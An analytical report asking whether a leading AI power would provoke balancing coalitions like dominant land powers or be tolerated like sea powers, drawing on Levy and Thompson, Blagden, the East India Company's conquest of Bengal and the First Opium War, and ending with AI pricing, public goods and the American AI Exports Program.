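# Whether AI dominance resembles sea power or land power in the threat it poses

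## Why did great powers seldom unite against the leading sea power?

An AI leader is the state, company or AI system with the most capable artificial intelligence and the largest share of the chips, data centres, electricity and skilled people needed to run it. The contest for that position is mostly over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Foreign customers do not usually hold a copy of such a model. They pay to send requests over the internet to computers that the maker controls. Open-weight models are the exception. Their makers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the maker's consent. An AI leader could therefore end up resembling a very large business that sells to every country without stationing soldiers in any of them. It could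 also be much more threatening, because a model that writes good software can help its owner break into other people's software, and because a seller can stop selling. In June 2026, an American order took two leading models offline worldwide.

European powers usually joined forces to stop a land power that came close to mastering the continent, as Napoleonic France did, but they seldom did so against the leading sea power, such as the Dutch Republic or later Britain. A land power's strength lies in armies that can invade and occupy its neighbours, while a sea power's lies in its navy and overseas trade. Acting to check a state that threatens to dominate is called balancing, and it can be external (allying against that state) or internal (building up one's own strength). An AI leader that expects a hostile coalition has reason to hide its progress, hurry, or share. Countries that expect no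 coalition have reason to make their own terms with the leader early. Whether an AI leader could expect the same exemption from balancing depends on why sea powers received it.

### The theory and the finding

*The Balance of Sea Power in the Early Modern Era (1648–1713)* (Janžekovič, 2024) traces the first explicit mention of a balance of power to a history of Italy that the diplomat Francesco Guicciardini wrote in the 1530s. It takes the classic definition from the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who described an arrangement in which no power is able "absolutely to predominate, or to prescribe laws to others". Vattel's wording does not mention territory, so a state that could dictate terms from offshore would upset the balance as surely as one that invaded.

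The modern theory adds survival as a motive. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself, and McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, describes balancing as their response when a rival threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful. States could instead join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* opens with the question of which happens more often, and treats the answer as critical to any grand strategy. Dominance tends to defeat itself if states usually balance, but it grows as others join the dominant power if they usually bandwagon.

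After the Cold War, no coalition of great powers formed against the United States, although it was stronger relative to other states than any state on record. Many scholars treated this as a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, disagreed, arguing that the theory was derived from continental Europe and holds only there and perhaps in some other self-contained continental systems. The United States instead led the global maritime system, whose leaders had seldom faced a coalition.

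Levy and Thompson compared coalitions in Europe and in the global system over the last five centuries, asking whether other great powers ally against the leading state more often or less often as power becomes more concentrated in its hands. They found frequent balancing in Europe but much less in the global system. Contrary to the standard theory, greater concentration of power at sea went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. It also went with alliances on the leader's side that were larger and more frequent than those against it.

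*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, an earlier conference paper by Levy and Thompson (2007), found systematic balancing in Europe against land powers that approached hegemony, meaning mastery of the system, but no such pattern against leading land powers that fell short of it. Since being first was not enough to provoke a coalition even on land, a fair comparison has to involve an AI leader whose advantage threatens to become mastery, not one that is only a few months ahead.

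### How the exemption worked

Levy and Thompson, in paragraphs reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), begin their explanation by arguing that states care most about keeping their territory whole and keeping their own form of government. A large army threatens both because it can cross a frontier, seize land, take or wreck resources, depose the rulers and impose a new political order.

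A navy can burn a port, stop a convoy or ruin a merchant class, but changing who governs in Vienna takes an army, and sea powers had small ones. They were also often small countries. Janžekovič gives seventeenth-century populations of around 20 million for France, about 5.5 million for England and a little under 2 million for the Dutch Republic, which would probably have struggled to garrison France.

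Sea powers also had different aims from land powers. Their navies existed mainly to protect and expand trade, while armies existed mainly to protect and perhaps expand territory. Levy and Thompson think this difference in aims matters more than the difference between ships and soldiers, because hegemony over markets, unlike hegemony over land and people, does not require political control of other great powers. (Outside Europe, sea powers conquered on an enormous scale, which raises a separate difficulty.) Britain is their standard case. It sought to stop any one state or group of states from gathering enough of Europe's resources to pay for a challenge at sea, but it did not seek to rule the continent itself. Scholars call a state that behaves this way an offshore balancer.

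Other states still resented sea powers for poor terms of trade and lack of access to distant markets. The claim is only that these grievances were small compared with the prospect of invasion. In 1915 the English writer Norman Angell contrasted British "marinism" with German militarism, and thought that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom. Angell was not impartial, since Britain was at war with Germany, but neutral states did have to make some comparison of this kind.

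A land power's reasons for tolerating a dominant navy do not explain why great powers would *join* it. The leading sea power was usually also the leading economy, and it supplied public goods, which others could use without paying. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* that the maritime leader benefits from freedom of navigation and protects it, while for everyone else the gains from access outweigh the disadvantage of conceding control of the sea. A continental state worried about a neighbor's army could also get money, ships and diplomatic backing from the leader, which had its own reasons to want that army contained. Levy and Thompson add another motive, a share of the spoils when the leader looked likely to win.

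An exception came in 1672, when England and France together attacked the Dutch Republic, the leading commercial and naval state of the age. The coalition did not last. Louis XIV's army overran much of the Republic and frightened other states into joining the Dutch side. England made peace in 1674, and fifteen years later it joined the Dutch in a much bigger alliance against Louis.

A French official noticed the pattern long before political scientists did. In 1800 Napoleon had the Comte d'Hauterive, who worked in the foreign ministry, write a manifesto to other nations. Hauterive complained that all the states of the continent had spent a century and a half fighting France in the name of the balance of power, while "seconding the efforts of England," in Janžekovič's translation, to destroy French sea power. He thought Europe had the wrong enemy. The manifesto was propaganda, and Napoleon's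 armies soon gave the rest of Europe more reasons to disagree with it. It is still useful evidence, because Hauterive would not have needed to make the case if continental governments had already feared the British navy as much as they feared French infantry.

States did sometimes combine against Britain at sea. Janžekovič points to the First League of Armed Neutrality (1780–83) and the Second (1800–01), both alliances of states that were neutral in Britain's wars. They formed because Britain used its command of shared sea routes to interfere with their merchant ships, though it had not tried to take their territory. The leagues had narrower aims than the coalitions against Napoleon. Their members wanted their cargoes let through and did not set out to end British predominance. The second league collapsed within months, in 1801, after the Russian tsar was murdered and the British navy attacked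 Copenhagen. Still, the leagues show that the public goods Britain supplied gave other states a reason to tolerate its lead only while it kept supplying them to neutrals.

Leading sea powers seldom faced grand coalitions, even though the evidence suggests that sea powers were quarrelsome. Gartzke and Lindsay found that countries whose navies were large for their level of military spending received more diplomatic recognition, projected power farther from home, and got into more militarized disputes. The last finding contradicts the common belief that sea power steadies international politics. Gartzke and Lindsay attribute it to mobility. A fleet can go almost anywhere, so its owner is tempted to meddle in more places, and nobody can be sure whether it will stay once things get dangerous. But quarrels over distant places did not threaten the home territory of a great power, and grand coalitions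 formed in response to threats of that kind.

### Blagden's objections

In 2011 *International Security*, which had published the article, printed an exchange between its authors and the political scientist David Blagden. They disagreed about why the leading sea powers had faced few coalitions, and about how much could be inferred from the number of coalitions. Blagden did not dispute that there had been few. Four of the objections matter for applying the idea to a new technology.

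One possible explanation is geography. Britain is an island and the United States has an ocean on each side. Perhaps their neighbours feared them less because the water would have protected those neighbours from *any* British or American state, whether or not it had chosen to invest in ships. Gartzke and Lindsay report a similar view from the realist scholar John Mearsheimer, who credits "the stopping power of water", the difficulty of landing an army on a defended shore and keeping it supplied, and gives little credit to the attractions of a liberal trading order. If the choice of naval power explains why rivals seldom united, a state can make such opposition less likely by how it arms itself. But if the water explains it, that choice doesn't help, and a leader whose power crosses borders without having to cross water can't expect the same restraint.

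The Dutch are the main evidence that leading sea powers seldom faced hostile coalitions because they chose navies over large armies, rather than because of geography. Levy and Thompson count the Netherlands as the leading sea power of the seventeenth century, but it was not an island, and Louis XIV's army invaded it by land. The theory's emphasis on small armies and commercial aims may therefore help explain the Dutch case where Mearsheimer's argument about water does not. But one small republic is weak support, and with under 2 million people the Dutch could hardly have threatened France by land whatever forces they chose to buy. The historical record contains too few leading sea powers, and too many of them surrounded by water, to separate the effects of geography and choice.

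Blagden also distinguished two kinds of naval power. Sea control is the ability to use the sea and keep others from using it. Power projection is the ability to use force on land, by bombardment or by landing troops. A fleet built for one may be poor at the other, and power projection is the one that ought to alarm a government ashore. The measure of naval strength in Thompson's earlier work with George Modelski misses this distinction. According to Janžekovič, they counted all ships with guns until 1655, then only ships with more than 30 guns, and from 1690 only those with more than 50. This is a reasonable way to judge who would win a sea battle, but it leaves out how many troops the winner could then land.

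The distinction weakens the measurement more than the explanation. Levy and Thompson based their argument on sea powers' weak capacity to invade and occupy, so by their own reasoning, a sea power whose navy could carry a conquering army would lose its exemption from opposing coalitions. The British naval theorist Julian Corbett made much the same point in 1911. In the passage that Gartzke and Lindsay quote, he wrote that wars between nations are decided by what an army can do to the enemy's territory, or by fear of what the fleet makes it possible for the army to do. Labeling a leader a "sea power" therefore doesn't establish how threatening it is, which depends on what its instruments can do to a government at home.

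A third difficulty is that the 2010 test counts only alliances, though states can also resist by arming. A tally of coalitions leaves out the battle fleet Germany built before 1914 with Britain in mind, as well as any dockyard a ruler enlarged out of fear without stating the reason. Janžekovič gives Blagden considerable support on this point. Between 1648 and 1713, naval states counted one another's warships and guns, employed agents to obtain ship lists, and expanded their fleets when rivals did. They also wrote the balance at sea into their alliance treaties. If that counts as balancing, leading sea powers faced rather more of it than the coalition figures suggest.

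Levy and Thompson described two responses to a dominant land power, defensive alliances and military build-ups, but the main finding of their article concerns only alliances, or external balancing. It therefore shows that states seldom formed coalitions against the leading sea power, and leaves open whether they armed against it. Arms build-ups are also harder to interpret than treaties, because a state may enlarge its fleet to counter the leader, to counter a local rival, or to satisfy its own admirals. A country that spends heavily on its own AI chips and models, but signs no treaty against anyone, is behaving as a number of countries did towards Britain.

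The last objection is that denying a coast to an enemy costs far less than commanding an ocean. An old naval saying has it that "a ship's a fool to fight a fort", and mines, torpedoes and missiles have since strengthened coastal defences. The strategist Barry Posen, in an argument Gartzke and Lindsay also summarize, holds that the United States commands the seas, the air and space, but that close to a determined opponent's shores it faces "contested zones" where the opponent can make operations expensive. On this reading, the lack of coalitions shows only that governments could protect themselves for the price of some coastal batteries and did not need allies to do so.

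That is compatible with the original argument, and in one way strengthens it, since cheap defence is part of why navies posed a weak threat to territory. But it also means that if a new weapon made coasts hard to defend, great powers could unite against the leading sea power even if its aims stayed peaceful and trade stayed open. Cheap defence cannot explain the other half of the finding, that great powers kept signing treaties with the British, because a country with good forts could have ignored Britain instead.

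### A world of sea powers

For anyone thinking about AI, the most important point in the exchange is Levy and Thompson's concession that a dominant sea power would be the greater threat in a system made up mostly of sea powers. This follows from their argument, since their 2010 article had already said that maritime powers threaten each other more than they threaten the leading land powers. A state that depends on its farmland and army can survive losing control of the sea, but a state that depends on trade cannot, so a rival that commands the trade routes threatens it roughly as much as Napoleon threatened Prussia.

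England and the Dutch Republic, the two most commercial states in Europe, fought three wars between 1652 and 1674, largely over trade and command of the sea, before Louis XIV became a greater threat to both. Janžekovič shows that they later negotiated the relative size of their fleets in alliance treaties. The practice returned in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty set the strengths of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Countries would not negotiate such exact ratios unless relative naval strength mattered to them.

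The exemption existed partly because most of Europe's great powers were land powers whose worst fears were on land. That may no longer be true of the great powers today. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, argues that the present order is maritime even though few people notice it. By Paine's figures, about half the world's people live near a coast, and coastal regions produce some two-thirds of the world's wealth. Ships deliver 90 percent of traded goods, measured by weight, and cables on the seabed carry 99 percent of communications between countries. A country can depend on the sea in these ways without being a sea power, and China and Russia have very large armies and long land frontiers. But a country that cannot supply its factories or process its payments without routes that another power controls has more to fear from that power than Prussia had to fear from the Royal Navy in 1800.

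The same reasoning applies to AI. As long as AI is just a useful import, most states can treat the leading AI power as inland monarchies treated the Dutch, with some envy but little alarm. If AI comes to do much of the work in every large economy, all the major states will depend on it as England and the Dutch Republic depended on trade, and the relevant comparison will be how those two treated each other.

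Levy and Thompson, who developed the theory, gave a further reason for caution in their 2007 paper. They wrote that the European and global systems of the last five centuries rested on a distinctive set of arrangements that are "probably not generalizable to other systems". They were not writing about AI, but the warning still applies. It does not follow that nobody will mind AI dominance just because AI companies sell services, as sea powers did. Individual parts of the theory's mechanism can be applied to another case, but only where they still hold.

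### Five tests

The five tests below are this report's interpretation of the exchange with Blagden, and the wording is the report's own. Each test takes one factor that plausibly kept coalitions from forming against the leading sea power and turns it into a question about another kind of leader.

1. Reach into others' home territory. Can the leader change who governs another great power, or how, without that power's consent? Navies mostly could not. The means are beside the point here: a tool that could bring down a government from a distance would count as an army, even if no soldier ever crossed a border.

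2. Aims. Does the leader want what other great powers already hold, or does it want to do business with them? This is the hardest test to apply from outside, and the answer can change with an election or a new chief executive, whereas a fleet takes years to build.

3. Shared gain. Do others get something from the leader's position that they would lose by bringing it down? The leagues of 1780 and 1800 are the warning. States that had lived with British command of the sea organized once Britain turned it on neutral shipping.

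4. A nearer danger. Is there someone closer and more frightening, against whom the leader is worth having as a friend? Nothing in this test is under the leader's control. The Dutch gained allies after 1672 because of what France did.

5. Cheap means of resistance. Can a weaker state protect itself for much less than the leader spends? For sea powers the answer was forts. For AI, open-weight models are one obvious candidate, since they give a customer something to fall back on, and better defensive software is another.

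The five tests differ in importance, so a leader that passes three of them may still face a coalition. Reach matters most, because a state that could depose its customers' governments would frighten them even if its prices were good and its intentions friendly. But reach depends on the other side's defences. A fleet that could do nothing to a fortified harbour could do great damage to an open one, so the first test cannot be answered without the fifth. Shared gain and a nearer danger leave a leader just as able to hurt others, and mostly explain why some great powers went beyond tolerating the strongest navy and took its side.

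## Did sea powers really refrain from conquest?

Sea powers refrained from conquest only in their dealings with other great powers. Levy and Thompson contrasted sea powers' commercial aims with "territorial aggrandizement against other great powers", not with conquest in general. Britain acquired most of India while it was staying out of land grabs on the continent of Europe. Its restraint shows how a sea power treated states that could hurt it back. Anyone using that restraint to predict the behaviour of an AI leader also needs to know how commercial sea powers treated those much weaker than themselves.

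### Bengal

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It worked from coastal trading posts with the permission of Indian rulers. In 1686 it went to war against the Mughal Empire, which then governed most of the subcontinent. It lost, and had to pay a fine to get its trading rights back. After 1707 the empire broke up into provinces whose governors ruled largely independently. Bengal was among the richest, and the Company had a fort there, at Calcutta.

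In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the new nawab (ruler) of Bengal, ordered the British East India Company to stop strengthening its fortifications. It refused, and he took Calcutta within days. But he could not attack Madras, the Company's base far down the coast, and a naval squadron and about 2,400 soldiers from there retook the town by early January 1757. Sea power contributed to the conquest of Bengal mainly by letting the Company lose a war on land, sail away and try again from bases the nawab could not reach.

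Bankers contributed more than ships to what followed. The Jagat Seths, a great Bengali banking house, feared for their money under the new nawab and joined a plot with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar. Robert Clive, who led the Company's troops, agreed to put Mir Jafar on the throne in return for very large payments. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, quotes an Indian historian's description of Plassey, fought on 23 June 1757, as "a transaction, not a battle". Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000, but most of the nawab's army was under generals who had joined the plot, and they did not fight. Fewer than thirty of the Company's men died.

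Much of the Company's further expansion followed from debt. Mir Jafar had promised more than his treasury held, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts. Mir Qasim then objected that the Company's employees traded without paying the duties charged to Bengali merchants. By 1763 he was at war with the Company, and he found allies in the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor. So a coalition formed against this commercial sea power, but only after the Company had shown that it could depose a government, and too late to stop it. The Company beat the allies at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *The Company's Sword* (Welsch, 2022) treats the grant as a prize of conquest, as did Warren Hastings, the Company's first governor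 general, who said the British title came "from the sword alone".

Nobody in London had to plan the conquests in India, although Clive did have a plan. In January 1759 he wrote to the minister William Pitt that 2,000 European soldiers would allow the Company to take sovereignty over Bengal, worth over £2 million a year, but he doubted that a "mercantile Company" could hold so much without the nation's help. Pitt thought the scheme practicable, but he feared that such an income in the Crown's hands would endanger liberty at home, and he seemed content to leave the matter to the Company. Clive's envoy warned Pitt that the Company would end up taking Bengal anyway for its own safety, regardless of profit. Roy cites the historian P. J. Marshall's finding that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as contrary to a trading company's interests.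 The conquests continued anyway. An observer who applied the second of the five tests, the leader's aims, by relying on what people in London said they wanted would have been badly wrong about India.

Land revenue let the Company spend more on war. By Roy's figures, 90 percent of the money for its wars came from India, and its income there rose from about £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818. Lenders kept lending to the Company because its tax base kept growing, and its interest-bearing debt rose from 120 percent of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300 percent in 1809. By 1805, according to Welsch, the Company had a standing army of more than 150,000, larger than the British Army. The vast majority were sepoys, Indian soldiers under white officers.

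Awadh, which had fought on the losing side at Buxar, kept its ruler and paid the Company to defend it. Roy puts those payments at about 74 percent of Awadh's revenue in the late 1780s and early 1790s, and notes that states in this position could no longer afford their own armies, while their treaties also limited what they could do militarily. The Company was still selling a service and had not conquered Awadh, but Awadh's government had lost most of its independence.

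### The First Opium War

China had restricted European traders much more tightly. The Qing dynasty confined them to one port, Canton (now Guangzhou), and made them deal only with a licensed guild of Chinese merchants, the Cohong. British traders paid for tea largely with opium from the Company's territory in India, although Chinese law prohibited the drug. In 1839 the Qing official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed the opium at Canton, and Britain sent a military expedition in response.

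Some British merchants at Canton had wanted a war with China for years. *Merchants of War and Peace*, a study of these traders, traces the case for war to private merchants outside the East India Company. By late 1834, most issues of their newspaper, the *Register*, carried arguments for attacking China. These merchants wanted only market access, the preference that is supposed to make sea powers tolerable.

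Britain committed about 19,000 troops to the First Opium War, nearly 7,000 of them from the Indian Army, against Qing forces of more than 220,000. But most Qing soldiers were far from the fighting at any given time, and the British could choose where to fight because they had steamers. The best known, the *Nemesis*, was an iron paddle ship that belonged to the East India Company. It drew only about six feet of water and could move against wind and current, so it could go where sailing warships could not. Steamers could also tow the big sailing ships upriver.

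Cheap coastal defence, which had helped European governments tolerate another country's navy, failed in China. In February 1841 a British force of about a thousand men took the forts guarding the river approach to Canton and had only five men wounded. The following month the *Nemesis* and a few other vessels went up a side channel that Chinese officials thought too shallow and too well fortified for foreigners. In three days they captured six forts and 105 guns, with three men wounded.

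The war continued after the British took Canton, because Beijing was more than a thousand miles away. In 1842 a British fleet settled it by going up the Yangtze. The fleet had over 70 ships and well over 13,000 men, according to Adrian Marshall's count, quoted in a Bookish Asia review of his book on the *Nemesis*. It took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal that carried grain to the capital crosses the river, and then threatened Nanjing. The Qing negotiators signed a treaty aboard a British warship on 29 August.

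China agreed to open five ports, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, divides the sum into 6 million for the opium, 3 million for merchants' unpaid debts and 12 million for Britain's war costs. The treaty also abolished the Cohong's monopoly and let British merchants deal with "whatever persons they please", according to the articles reproduced in The National Archives' *Hong Kong and the Opium Wars*. The emperor kept his throne and the British army left, but Britain had rewritten China's commercial law by force. Vattel thought a balance of power should prevent this kind of dictation.

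The other Western powers asked for similar terms and got them, rather than defending China. This fits the pattern Levy and Thompson found. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, Britain's treaty was the first of a series of "unequal treaties" that Britain and the other powers extended and maintained for almost a century.

### Weapons, money and allies

British aims were commercial in Bengal and China, as they mostly were in Europe, but the gap in capability differed. This gap is how much more force a trading power can use in a given place than the other side can resist with, counting money and organization as well as weapons. France had the advantage on land, since Britain's army could not have marched on Paris by itself.

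The best evidence that the gap mattered is that the same traders changed their behaviour in the same places as it widened. The Company begged the Mughal emperor for pardon in 1690 and dictated terms to a later emperor in 1765. British merchants put up with the restrictions at Canton for some eighty years before Britain ended them by force. These comparisons aren't clean, because the opium trade grew enormously over the same period and the Company lost its monopoly of British trade with China in the 1830s, which brought in less patient merchants. But it's unlikely that traders only became greedy in the nineteenth century.

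Historians disagree about what the gap consisted of. Daniel Headrick, in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), stresses technology. He argues that river steamers, quinine and breech-loading rifles made conquest in Asia and Africa cheap enough to be worth attempting, and the *Nemesis* is one of his main examples. J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), rejects that kind of explanation for the late fifteenth to the late eighteenth century, arguing that Europeans then had no general military superiority over Asian and African states. In his account, Europeans deferred to the strong states and dominated the sea mostly because local rulers were focused on land and took little interest in it.

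Headrick and Sharman are largely writing about different centuries, so both can be right. The Opium War belongs to Headrick's period, and the British showed clear military superiority when they took a set of river forts with only five men wounded. Bengal belongs to Sharman's period and is his most difficult case. An otherwise favourable reviewer on StrategyPage complains that he does not properly explain how the British succeeded in India.

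Roy's evidence supports Sharman on weapons. Indian rulers hired so many European officers that by the later eighteenth century Europeans no longer had a separate body of military knowledge, and Mysore, in the south, made cast-iron cannon under European supervision. Roy attributes the Company's success to its finances. Indian states paid for their wars by granting tax concessions and land rights to their commanders, so each war left the treasury weaker. The Company instead gave landlords property rights they could sell, in return for compliance, and kept the revenue. It was also lucky in its location, since Bengal in 1795 yielded about £52 in revenue per square mile, compared with about £33 in the lands of the Peshwa, the leading ruler of the Maratha states of western India.

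If Roy is right, much of the gap between the Company and the Indian states opened after the Company began to conquer, and as a result of its conquests. In 1756, a rich province with a large army faced a few hundred foreigners in a weak fort. Roy estimates that the revenue Indian states collected fell from about £38 million around 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million in 1800, while the Company's rose. A modest advantage can therefore be more dangerous than it first appears if the gains from using it fund a larger one.

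Local allies mattered too. *The East India Company and the Rise of British India, 1740–1820*, a chapter by the political scientist Andrew Phillips, describes how the Company assembled a "multicultural conquest coalition" by methods that earlier Asian empire-builders had used. In *Commitment and Conquest*, Oak and Swamy (2009) call military strength a mixed blessing for the Company because it could have driven Indian states to unite against it. They argue that this did not happen because those states found the Company's promises more credible than one another's. Indian states did form an alliance against the Company in 1763–64, but the argument fits the early 1790s well, when the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad fought beside the Company against Tipu Sultan of Mysore and took shares of his land. The Company went to war with the Marathas themselves in 1803. In a later, more moderate version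 of the argument, Oak and Swamy (2010) accept military strength and mutual distrust as causes of the conquest and add the Company's imperfect credibility as another.

These findings complicate the idea of a capability gap without removing it. In China, where the British had far better weapons and few local partners, they extracted a treaty and left the Qing to govern. In Bengal their weapons were only slightly better, but they had Indian bankers, soldiers and landlords on their side, and they ended up as the government. Superior force seems to have been enough for dictating terms, whereas ruling required collaborators. (Britain may also simply not have wanted to rule China, which had more people than all of Europe.)

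Prejudice may also explain why Britain conquered Bengal but not France. Hastings defended conquest in India by arguing that the country lacked civil government, so force that would be illegitimate in Europe was acceptable there. His prosecutor, Edmund Burke, derided this as "geographical morality". Prejudice must have made conquest easier to excuse. But Hastings was justifying an empire that already existed, and whatever the Company's men thought of Indians in 1690, they apologized to the emperor because they had lost.

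### A wide lead in AI

A later section considers whether an AI lead could grow that wide. If the lead stays narrow enough that other major states can still seriously damage the leader, Britain's treatment of France is a sensible guide. If it leaves everyone else far behind, Bengal and Qing China are better precedents, and the absence of coalitions against the Royal Navy is much less informative. A state would not be safe merely because it is a great power today, since the Qing ruled the world's most populous country when the *Nemesis* arrived.

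A leading power can also treat different countries differently at the same time. In the 1790s Britain subsidized allies in Europe while extracting money from Awadh. Most countries today have no frontier model of their own, and the Indian precedent may apply to them well before it applies to China or the United States. Awadh is probably a closer parallel than Bengal, because a state that buys its defence from an AI leader could keep its flag, ministers and elections but lose the ability to refuse the next contract.

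A coalition against an AI leader would have more trouble deciding when to act than Napoleon's enemies, who could recover from a lost campaign and form another alliance. When Mir Qasim's allies fought the Company, it already controlled part of Bengal's revenue, and their defeat gave it the rest. States that wait for proof of an AI leader's bad intentions may face the same problem if its lead helps it make further gains, as the Company's did. Peaceful intentions at the start would be weak reassurance, since the Company conquered India even though many people in London sincerely opposed it.

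The Company had one constraint that an AI leader might escape. It depended on Indian soldiers to rule, and in 1857 a large part of its army rebelled. Suppressing the revolt took a bloody war, after which Britain ended the Company's rule. A leader whose AI systems could do much of the work of soldiers, clerks and tax collectors would need fewer local people to cooperate and have less to fear from their refusal.

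## How far does selling AI to the world resemble maritime trade?

An AI leader makes its money roughly as the Dutch Republic did, by trading with foreigners it does not govern. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire brief on its IPO filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss. If foreign customers still supplied a third of that revenue, they paid Anthropic more than $5.5 billion in three months.

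Anthropic could not easily do without its foreign customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay that only if its sales grow enormously, which seems unlikely if it stops selling to most of the world.

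An American AI leader also needs foreign suppliers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that frontier models run on, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells commercially. China dominates the supply of several critical minerals. The leader therefore buys from some of the countries that might join a coalition against it.

Conquest would add little to the business of selling AI. If an army seized Taiwan's chip factories, they would probably stop working without Dutch machines, imported parts and the engineers who run them. Data centres need land and electricity, but a company can rent the land and buy the electricity. A state might still fight over chip factories to keep a rival from using them, and this is the most plausible way for AI to cause a war over territory. But winning such a war would give the leading country nothing new to sell.

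American officials describe their aims in terms that fit the sea-power pattern. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* refers to "establishing global dominance through technology exports". This is very close to the hegemony over markets that Levy and Thompson thought other great powers could tolerate. A government that wants to dominate by exporting needs its customers to stay solvent and willing to buy, which makes the word "dominance" less alarming here than in most contexts.

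### What buyers gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a service is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it. Suppose a Portuguese insurer would pay up to $10 to have an AI system check a claim, and the price is $1. The insurer gains $9 on each claim, and this gain does not appear in the seller's accounts. A foreign country's total gain from AI can therefore be much larger than what it pays.

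That gain grows as prices fall, and they have been falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI ability, covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

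If the price fell 13-fold, the insurer would pay about 8 cents per check instead of $1. It would save 92 cents on each claim it already checks, which is modest beside the $9 it was already gaining. It could also start checking small claims where a check is worth only 50 cents. Once a service is cheap, most of the further benefit comes from new uses like these, so countries with low incomes and many low-value tasks may gain the most.

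The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Readers of Roodman and Bye's post raised two other objections. The first was that investors are subsidizing the price. They probably are, but charging half of what a service costs lowers the price only 2-fold, which explains very little of a 700-fold fall. The second, stronger objection was that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and the cost of those falls more slowly. The insurer would therefore save less than the benchmark figures suggest.

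The third of the five tests is how much other states would lose by bringing the leader down, which is less than they gain from AI as a whole. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly before competitors and better technology force the price down. If so, buyers owe much of their gain to competition among sellers. The Portuguese insurer would lose very little if one supplier disappeared and another offered the same check for a few cents more.

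So the case for tolerating an AI leader because of what it sells depends on the work that only the newest models can do. For everything else the leader is useful but replaceable. That gives other countries less reason to defend its position, and also less reason to fear it. (A buyer can also gain from every purchase and still fall behind a seller that gains more, which is a different reason for worry.)

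### Charts, pirates and software flaws

Britain gave other states some benefits even if they bought nothing from British merchants. The Admiralty set up a Hydrographic Office in 1795 and by the 1820s was selling its charts to merchant captains. In 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers, whose corsairs raided Mediterranean shipping, and forced its ruler to free more than a thousand captives, few of them British. This made Danish and Neapolitan shipowners safer, whether or not they traded with London.

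AI developers could supply something similar for software. Programmers everywhere build their products with open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone may use. An AI model can help write a machine-checkable proof that such a library has some property, such as never crashing with a memory error. The proof is written in a formal language, and a separate, much simpler program checks every step. Writing such a proof by hand can take experts years for one large program.

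A published proof would be at least as much a public good as an Admiralty chart was. Once the proof and the library were public, the developer couldn't easily keep a Chinese bank from benefiting from them. The bank could also check the proof itself instead of trusting the developer, whereas a captain with a British chart had to trust the surveyor. A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state, so attackers might still find another way in. But it would help defenders in every country, including countries that dislike the leader in AI.

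The ability to find software flaws is harder to share safely. Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, wrote in April 2026 about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in the software behind banking, communications and infrastructure. Anthropic was restricting access to it. Kempe added that central bankers and finance officials meeting in Washington that month brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth or energy prices.

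When an AI developer reports a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to break in. The leader also decides who gets to look for flaws first, so a bank outside the chosen group has to hope that a member uses the same software. Britain's anti-piracy patrols were also both a protection and a threat, since the ships that bombarded Algiers could have bombarded Naples. But Naples could see a fleet coming, while a government usually can't tell whether a foreign company is keeping quiet about a flaw in the government's tax software.

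### What the United States is offering

The American government has two main programs for spreading its AI abroad. President Trump created the first, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order in 2025. CyberScoop quotes the order as seeking to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The government has since renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

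Under the program, groups of companies put together packages that American diplomats then promote to foreign buyers. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package has to cover five layers:

- chips and other hardware, including cloud services
- data systems
- AI models
- security
- applications, for instance in health care or finance

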